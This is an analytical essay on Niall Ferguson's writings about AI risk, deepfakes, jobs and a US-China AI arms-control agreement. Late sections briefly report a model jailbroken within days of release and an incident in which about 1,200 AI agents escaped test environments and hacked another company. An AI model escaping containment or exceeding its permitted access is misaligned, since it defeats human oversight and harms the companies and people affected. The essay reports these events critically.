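Ferguson limited his warning to large language models and did not object to systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which had worked out the structures of around 200 million proteins. He quoted the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's account of ChatGPT as a next-word predictor. But after reading a long technical report on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, he decided that the model was much smarter than he was.

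Ferguson saw the danger of manipulation in an answer that GPT-4 had given Hoffman. When Hoffman asked what harm language models might do to culture, GPT-4 listed bland, repetitive writing and then "manipulation and deception". Ferguson told Hoffman that the second was a much bigger problem than Hoffman acknowledged. But the answer is poor evidence for this, because if Wolfram is right about how GPT-4 works, it was repeating what people had already written about the risks.

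Ferguson then returned to the term "inhuman intelligence", now using it to mean a machine that people had trained to sound like themselves. He compared it to the invaders in Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). In Liu's universe, every civilisation wants above all to survive, resources are finite, and no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions or of how fast its technology will advance. Each therefore has reason to strike first. Ferguson also drew on John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951), in which people farm dangerous plants for their oil, which works until most of humanity goes blind and the plants start killing people.

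Ferguson suggested that a language model might turn on people in the same way, because people feed it text saying that humans are wrecking the climate, and the obvious solution is to get rid of humans. This argument is weaker than the one in *Doom*, where people gave the AI a goal and it pursued the goal too literally. Here nobody gives the model a goal, and it does not acquire a wish to stop climate change by learning to predict sentences about it.

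Ferguson wrote that AI would use its power of imitation to drive people mad one by one and then into civil war, rather than send killer robots. He cited a Belgian father of two who killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change. He also quoted Manny Rincon-Cruz, a Hoover colleague, who said that language models "don't manipulate atoms or bits; they manipulate us". Ferguson saw less risk that a future model would "decide" to wipe people out than that people would destroy one another by using it for bad ends. He compared the result to Raskolnikov's nightmare in *Crime and Punishment*, in which all humanity goes mad and slaughters itself.

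The column therefore contains two arguments that need different evidence. Yudkowsky's depends on an AI far more capable than any that existed in 2023, with aims that its makers cannot control. Ferguson's needs only existing models and dishonest people, so it is much easier to believe, but deception falls far short of extinction. Propaganda has helped to start wars, but none has come close to killing everyone. The two arguments also call for different remedies, since a moratorium on stronger models would not have stopped anyone from lying with GPT-4, and rules on political advertising would do nothing about a superintelligence. Ferguson applied the alarm of the first argument to the second. The title of his *Spectator* interview on the column, *Why AI won't kill you and what Sam Altman got wrong*, fits poorly with the view expressed there, that people should take the doomsayers seriously.

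### The deepfake forecast

Ferguson ended the column with a testable prediction that people would use GPT-4 in 2024 to "flood the zone" with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. He told anyone who couldn't foresee this to email Yudkowsky and make sure it was really him who replied.

There was no such flood in 2024. Tuquero (2024), who reviewed the American campaign for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the most successful falsehoods, about voting machines and postal ballots, spread through ordinary text posts and pictures taken out of context. Facebook's owner, Meta, reported that AI content on politics, elections and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. In January a New Orleans magician spent 20 minutes and $1 cloning President Biden's voice for a telephone message that told New Hampshire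 Democrats not to vote in their primary. Few people copied him, and Russian propagandists who wanted to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run accident hired an actress.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that *Wired* magazine had collected. Their article *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that half of them involved no intent to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated what the same fake would have cost without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count of misinformation about the American election in which crude edits made without AI were seven times as common as AI fakes. They concluded that misinformation had never been limited by a shortage of lies, because spreading a lie is harder than making one and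 people mostly believe lies that suit their existing views. *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis by Carr and Köhler (2024) for the Munich Security Conference, likewise found AI disinformation rarer and less effective than people had expected.

These counts include only the fakes that people noticed, and a program that writes plausible comments is harder to detect than a fake video. Precautions may also have helped. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of candidates. Ferguson's joke about the email came closer to what happened than his forecast did. Donald Trump falsely claimed that a real crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, and a candidate in North Carolina blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him. Deepfakes gave both men an excuse, but alarm about deepfakes can add to the distrust that makes such excuses plausible.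 *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight Institute, warns that such alarm could reduce people's satisfaction with democracy.

AI-generated campaign material came closer to a flood in the 2026 midterm elections. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) cited a count of more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose it to voters. According to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026), most came from Republican campaigns and showed Democrats in invented scenes. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) describes how OpenAI caught Iranian operatives using ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Real outlets published some of the stories. That operation is much nearer to what Ferguson feared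 than most of the fakes of 2024.

Ferguson was right that political fakes would multiply but wrong about when. The number of advertisements and the money spent on them don't show whether the fakes change many votes. There is some support for Hoffman's hope, which Ferguson had mocked, that AI could "flood the zone with truth". In tests by the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But according to Ahmed, who worked on the tests, most could not recognise AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

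### Nvidia, jobs and Harari

In early 2024 Ferguson wrote another Bloomberg column on AI, which was mainly about OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia and hardly mentioned manipulation. In the version BQ Prime reprinted as *Resistance Is Futile, But Maybe Not With AI*, he asked who would make money, whether the boom was a bubble and what would happen to jobs. He saw early signs that the excitement had passed its peak. Amazon had described its near-term AI revenue as relatively small, while Altman was talking of needing $7 trillion, as much as President Biden's entire proposed annual budget. Ferguson expected office employment to shrink.

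Ferguson argued that even large errors in estimating the computing power AI needs to match educated humans at every mental task hardly affect forecasts of when it will do so. If the size of models doubles every six months, underestimating the necessary computing power by a factor of *k* makes the forecast too early by only 6 × log₂ *k* months. That is about 20 months for a tenfold error and about 40 for a hundredfold error, close to the figures he gave. But he had written earlier in the same column that this growth must slow to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles every two years. At that pace, a tenfold error makes the forecast more than six and a half years too early. His argument therefore depends on a growth rate that he did not expect to last.

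At the end, Ferguson returned to deepfakes, which he suggested might frighten the public into demanding regulation. He thought resistance to new technology usually fails, as the Luddites' did, but offered human cloning as an exception, saying that the United States had banned it in 2003. In fact, the bill to ban it passed the House of Representatives but never passed the Senate.

In March 2025 Ferguson reviewed *Nexus*, a history of information networks by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. In the review, *The Doom Nexus*, Ferguson (2025) called Harari a prophet of the End Times whose alarmism about AI rested on "shallow scholarship". He accused Harari of writing the same book repeatedly and concluded that the "doom-mongering" sold, rather than the history.

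This fits poorly with Ferguson's 2023 column. Harari also calls AI "alien intelligence", as Jeffries noted in the *Literary Review*. In a talk the same month as the column, Harari argued, much as Ferguson did, that AI could threaten civilisation through its command of language alone, without the killer robots of science fiction. The two pieces by Ferguson do not strictly contradict each other, since a reviewer can accept a conclusion and object to the scholarship behind it. But his own column was no more scholarly, as it rested on three novels, one suicide and a chatbot's answer. He is also poorly placed to complain about selling doom, since he has published a book called *Doom* and, in September 2026, a column called *AIpocalypse Now*.

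### AI and Holocaust denial

Ferguson made a fuller case about manipulation in *The Death of History*, the July 2026 essay he wrote with Levin. The two argue that earlier Holocaust deniers imitated scholarship, so historians could refute them. Richard Evans did so in court in 2000, when David Irving lost his libel case against the historian Deborah Lipstadt. Ferguson and Levin say the new influencers mock the subject or celebrate the killing in clips a few seconds long. These clips make no factual claim that a historian could refute, and young viewers move on before a historian can respond.

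Ferguson and Levin say AI contributes to this in several ways. Recommendation systems, which choose what each user sees, favour whatever keeps people watching, and outrage does that well. Propagandists use AI to make images and to render Hitler's speeches in English in an imitation of his voice. Automated accounts then fill the comments with agreement, so that young viewers think these opinions are normal. Ferguson and Levin expect future bots to form lasting relationships with users and exploit their private anxieties.

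This is an important improvement on the 2023 column. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that AI makes lies easier to produce but not easier to spread. A crowd of bots could help them spread, both by causing the recommendation system to rate a post as popular and by persuading readers that everyone agrees with it.

The essay does not measure how much of this happens. It says that a "growing proportion" of the hostile accounts are bots but gives no figure, and most of the villains it names are human beings with large audiences. In its own test on TikTok, six of the ten videos that came after a few right-leaning ones were of Hitler speaking, which is disturbing but a very small sample. It reports that 18 per cent of voters aged 18 to 22 think the Jewish community has harmed the United States, against about 6 per cent of those aged 45 and over, but this difference between age groups does not show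 how much AI had to do with it. The essay's best figures concern the failure of moderation. Of the 100 most-viewed posts denying the Holocaust on X, only two carried a visible correction from other users.

Their remedies are modest. Platforms could make users prove that they are human, but requiring passports would end anonymity and expose dissidents, and biometric systems that conceal a person's name are still flawed. They also hope people will learn to treat watching such material as shameful, like dropping litter, and they conclude that historians are "powerless".

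Other writers rejected that conclusion. *Have Historians Really Failed in the Fight Against Holocaust Denial?* (Share, 2026) agreed about algorithms and AI but disputed the history. Stephanie Share, who has studied Holocaust denial for more than twenty years, describes an international movement with its own publishers, journals and conferences, including a state-supported conference in Tehran in 2006. The movement still publishes books, and the influencers recycle its arguments. She thinks historians have won the argument over the facts and must now compete for attention. In a symposium in The Free Press, the military historian Victor Davis Hanson blamed scholars for staying silent and urged them to make podcasts and use the new technologies themselves. The French philosopher Bernard-Henri Lévy replied in *History Is Not Dead. It Is Under Attack* (2026) that the battle was only beginning.

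Share's distinction is the most useful of these replies. Ferguson judged failure by his own case, and a historian who has produced more than 30 hours of television might well feel defeated by an eight-second clip. But nothing in the essay suggests that the evidence for the Holocaust has become weaker or that fewer people can find it. Hanson's advice is less persuasive because Ferguson has already spent decades following it.

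By August 2026 Ferguson's worries had changed again. In his column on science fiction that month, he imagined a frontier model running amok and emptying the accounts of a medium-sized bank, or escalating a cyberwar between the superpowers into a world war. In 2023 he had endorsed Rincon-Cruz's remark that language models manipulate people, not bits. Companies have since let the models operate software on their own, and his newer fears don't depend on anyone being deceived.

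## AI as an arms race: the 2026 case for a US-China agreement

Ferguson had already explained that June why he feared a cyberwar between the superpowers. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), his working paper for Hoover, described two races that hardly anyone controls, one among about five American companies to build the best frontier models and the other between the United States and China. He wanted the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and the two governments to sign an arms control agreement. The Free Press ran his article on the same theme the next day.

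Ferguson listed nine things that limit the race, including electricity, advanced chips, the number of elite engineers and the capacity of capital markets, but not regulation. He contrasted this with nuclear power, where every American utility joined a common safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a budget of $10 million, which he reckoned was less than a top laboratory pays one senior researcher. In March 2026 the White House had asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator and to stop the states from regulating AI development. On the day Ferguson dated his paper, President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

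### Horses, investment and abundance

Ferguson admitted that Americans had turned against AI before feeling much of its effect. His best evidence on jobs was a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 6 per cent in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or 16 per cent after Brynjolfsson controlled for other factors. Brynjolfsson's critics attribute the fall to interest rates and other causes.

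For the longer term, Ferguson relied on a comparison with horses, taken from a 2023 paper by the historian Matthew Lowenstein. Humans bred horses in great numbers while they needed them and stopped once they had engines. By Ferguson's figures, Britain had 3.3 million horses in 1911 and 21,000 in 1965, which he called a decline of 98 per cent. Those figures give a decline of 99.4 per cent, but the 1911 figure covers all horses and the 1965 figure only those still working on farms. He may have taken the percentage from a source that compared only farm horses, since a 98 per cent fall to 21,000 implies a starting point of about 1.05 million.

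Ferguson reports that the number of farm horses in the United States fell by 92 per cent, from about 20 million to 1.6 million in 1974. But he says the country has roughly 7 million horses today, which he attributes to a fondness for riding.

The correction barely affects the history, because engines did put nearly all working horses out of work. The analogy is weaker as a guide to people. Horse numbers collapsed because owners stopped breeding animals they had no use for. People don't have children to supply employers with workers, and they can vote, own shares in the machines and tax the companies that replace them. Those protections fail only if AI escapes human control, which is the case Lowenstein had in mind. Even then, the Hoover Institution acknowledges in its summary of his paper that the analogy has limitations. Ferguson went further and suggested that birth rates are collapsing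 partly because people sense their own obsolescence, but birth rates in rich countries began to fall long before chatbots existed.

His other calculation concerns the investment boom. He supposed that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. A 10 per cent return on $9 trillion is $900 billion of profit a year, after energy and depreciation, and he concluded that this requires revenue of $2.7 trillion. The formula behind that step is:

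revenue needed = investment × rate of return ÷ profit margin

The answer is $2.7 trillion only if a third of revenue is profit, an assumption he did not state. The companies would need $4.5 trillion in revenue at a 20 per cent margin, or $1.8 trillion at 50 per cent.

A profit margin of a third is a plausible guess. If all the equipment wore out in five years, depreciation would cost $1.8 trillion a year. Adding the $900 billion of profit gives $2.7 trillion, before electricity and staff. Buildings last much longer than chips, so the actual figure would be lower. Ferguson also calculated the required revenue only for the top of his range. At $4 trillion, the same return and margin require $1.2 trillion, less than half as much.

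In August Ferguson criticized the opposite forecast, that AI will make everything plentiful. Elon Musk had told *The Economist* in July that robots would produce more than people could consume, so nobody would need money and work would become a hobby, like growing vegetables. Musk said he got these ideas from Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent Minds look after genetically perfected humans. Ferguson replied that the novels assume limitless abundance and an AI whose aims match those of the species around it, both very unlikely.

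Ferguson spent much of the column on Banks's Scottish socialism and dialogue, which have no bearing on the economics. The June paper answers Musk better by listing the scarce chips, power stations and skilled workers that AI needs. But the comparison with horses also assumes machines cheap enough to do most human work, and such machines would produce an enormous amount. Ferguson and Musk are therefore closer than the column suggests, and they differ mainly over who would get the output and who would control the machines. Musk is not a consistent optimist, since Garton Ash notes that he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of killer robots murdering everyone.

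### The companies and the Mafia

Ferguson compared the AI companies to the five families in *The Godfather*, who fight over the new trade in narcotics. His main example was Anthropic, which had developed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and given it to more than 50 large organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Ferguson thought the programme looked altruistic but was really a threat to Anthropic's rivals, because it showed important customers how powerful the company's weapon was.

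He added that a government regulator could no more restrain these companies than the FBI could restrain the Mafia in the 1950s and 1960s. Events proved him wrong within a fortnight. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, records that users got round its safeguards within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, recounts the episode. A company with offices, contracts and shareholders usually has to obey the law, whereas drug traffickers defy it because their whole trade is illegal.

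Ferguson's remedy for this race was a binding agreement between all the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because he thought criminals, lunatics and foreign adversaries were certain to use them. He wrote that the models "are not a consumer product" and that the companies should never have sold them as cheap subscriptions. The proposal would make misuse harder, but the companies could still build stronger models in private. This creates a problem for the rest of his argument, because he believed that Mythos, itself a restricted model, had frightened Beijing, and an American rule that kept the best models secret might frighten it more.

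Ferguson's own history of nuclear power also suggests that tight restrictions on AI could deprive people of its benefits while armies kept the weapons. He noted that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors. He took this as a warning about how people use new technology, but he blamed the decline of nuclear power partly on political overreaction to a few accidents.

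The idea of slowing down soon became popular in the industry. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government at the end of July to support international work on tools to "pace" development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. But Ferguson wrote in *AIpocalypse Now* that once everyone begins talking about an issue, the probability of a rational decision usually falls to zero.

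That column quotes the strongest objection to his own proposal. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, with outside evaluators to police their competitors. He suspected that they also feared lawsuits if their models enabled a large cyberattack. The accusation fits Ferguson's plan even better than Amodei's, because a pact between sellers to keep their best products off the market is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Congress could answer much of this objection by imposing the rule itself. Even if Sacks is right about their motives, the models could still be dangerous.

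Ferguson asked five chatbots for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Grok gave about 2 per cent, the Chinese model Kimi 1 to 5 per cent, Claude well under 5 per cent and ChatGPT about 10 per cent. Gemini declined to give its own figure but put researchers' estimates at near zero to more than 50 per cent. Ferguson reported that the models "admit" to a range from below 10 per cent to above 50, but no model had given an estimate above 10. The answers would be weak evidence even if he had summarised them correctly, because chatbots learn from what people have written about the risk and he asked the question only once, demanding a two-sentence reply.

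He was right to give more weight to what models had done. The journalist Nick Bryant (2026) reports in *The Perfect Apocalypse* that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Investigators can examine an event like that, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a report on it. But the incident happened during a company's own testing, so a ban on public release would not have prevented it.

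The companies have not adopted such a ban. In September the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, advised readers to try both Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill is more drastic than anything Ferguson proposed, and it has not become law.

### The atomic monopoly and Taiwan

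Ferguson considered the race with China much more dangerous. Mythos had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system many organisations use for firewalls. An attacker needs only one such flaw, while a defender must find and repair them all, so he thought advances in frontier AI would favour attackers at first. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Until then the United States had a weapon that China lacked, and Ferguson compared this to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the Americans had the atomic bomb.

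Ferguson feared that Xi Jinping would act before the Americans used their advantage. Xi's obvious move was to take control of the Taiwan Strait and with it TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson borrowed a scenario from his Hoover colleague Eyck Freymann in which China, instead of invading, claims the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan and leaves Washington to decide whether to resist. The United States had used up much of its stock of some weapons in its war with Iran, which made resistance harder. Ferguson believed this crisis was much closer than most experts assumed.

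The history of 1945 to 1949 only partly supports him. Stalin escaped the American nuclear monopoly by building a bomb, not by attacking the United States. But his 1948 blockade of West Berlin is a good precedent for Freymann's scenario, because it was a step short of war that left the Americans to decide whether to shoot. They flew in supplies instead, and Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months.

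Ferguson's fear is more plausible if the American lead in AI is going to last. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, but a ruler who expects to catch up within 18 months has less reason to risk a war than one who expects to stay behind. Seizing TSMC also would not protect Chinese computers from an immediate attack, since China would need time to build better models with chips from the captured factories.

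In a May 2026 essay that Ferguson quotes at length, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. It wanted to keep the export controls on advanced chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs. The aim was to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

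This is a serious alternative to Ferguson's policy, and part of his reasoning supports it. He thinks China should negotiate because it is behind, so a longer American lead ought to make it keener to do so. But the controls also make Taiwan's factories more valuable to Beijing, and Ferguson points out that the old threat to destroy them in an invasion becomes less believable if America's advantage depends on them. The dispute is over whether China would respond to a widening gap by bargaining or by seizing what it lacks. Ferguson's evidence on Chinese thinking is thin. He cites an article in which Chen Yixin, China's state security chief, called for more work on the risks of "frontier technologies", which is compatible with either response.

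*The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, argues that the race has no single finishing line and that neither country can achieve true dominance. If so, China has less to fear from coming second. But Xi may disagree, and the danger Ferguson describes depends on what Xi believes.

### Who can afford the race

Ferguson's other reason for an agreement was financial. Invoking Ferguson's Law, he argued that a country already spending more on interest than on defence should not be in an arms race with anyone. In October he developed the point in *Foreign Affairs* with Eric Schmidt and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute. They call the United States and China AI empires. Other countries depend on models they cannot inspect and on services that a foreign company can reprice or withdraw overnight. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo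 tipo de imperio* (2026) reports that they compare AI to the silver that sustained Habsburg Spain.

The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and factories but not the most advanced chips. For Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, the decisive question is therefore who can pay for the race, rather than who first builds an AI as capable as a human. They argue that a great power can have any two of technological leadership, worldwide strategic commitments and generous welfare for its citizens, but can hardly afford all three. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation, calls this the great-power trilemma.

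One of the paper's examples is the British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while a Liberal government introduced old-age pensions. But Britain paid for both by raising taxes, and it still had the larger fleet in 1914. Ferguson himself argued in *The Pity of War* that governments could have afforded to spend more on weapons before 1914. The trilemma describes a hard choice about taxes, which a country can postpone for a long time if it grows quickly or taxes more.

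The economist Andrew Watt made the familiar objection that debt in a country's own currency is not a crushing burden. He also urged readers to separate financial claims from real resources. The US government can always create dollars, but it cannot create engineers or power stations in the same way. Several of the limits Ferguson listed in June are limits on real resources, and they would constrain the United States even if it had no debt.

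### An agreement with China

Ferguson wanted the United States and China to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to create a non-proliferation regime, like the one for nuclear weapons, for models as capable as Mythos. It would be part of a new détente, as Kissinger had recommended in 2023. Ferguson acknowledged that the Soviets would not discuss limits on their weapons until they had caught up, but he thought China should talk now because it was behind and exposed to an American attack.

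The best-known precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, is evidence against this argument. Moscow was behind and vulnerable, yet it rejected the plan, which Ferguson had cited in 2023 as a reason to doubt that a worldwide ban could succeed. He argues that weakness gives a state reason to accept limits, but a weaker state may refuse them because they could make its weakness permanent. His plan is unclear about whether China would have to stay behind. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep the bombs they had already tested, but in June 2026 China had no model equal to Mythos. Either the United States would have to let China build one first, or China would have to promise not to build one.

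Verification is the other great difficulty, and the June paper does not explain how either side would check on the other. American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, and inspectors can measure stocks of uranium, but an AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Schneier writes that there are no technical means of verifying the integrity of an AI system, and he assumes that rival frontier models are at most a few months behind the leader. Inspectors could count data centres and chips, which would show how much computing power a country has but not how the country has used it. In October Ferguson and his co-authors were more specific than he had been in June, suggesting limits on models that pass set thresholds in cyberattack or biological design, and conditions for releasing them. According to Huxiu's summary, however, supervision would be hard.

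Because of the political obstacles, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued for smaller steps in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026). He wrote that the two governments do not yet agree on what the worst risks are, and that neither has tools to judge with confidence whether a model is safe. He would start with talks on how each side tests its models and keeps them from escaping, without revealing how to defeat the safeguards. The two could also plan for crises, such as an American model going rogue in a Chinese company's network, and invest in ways to verify later promises.

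Singer's approach is closer to how the first détente began. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, nine years before they limited their long-range missiles. But this approach is slow, and if Ferguson is right that a crisis over Taiwan is near, there aren't nine years to build trust. A hotline would still be more useful in that crisis than a treaty under negotiation.

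American and Chinese delegations planned to meet in mid-September to discuss AI risks. By early December the two governments had announced no agreement of the kind Ferguson wants. Anthropic has moved somewhat closer to his position. In May it asked for a longer lead over China, and in September Amodei added that democracies should coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".
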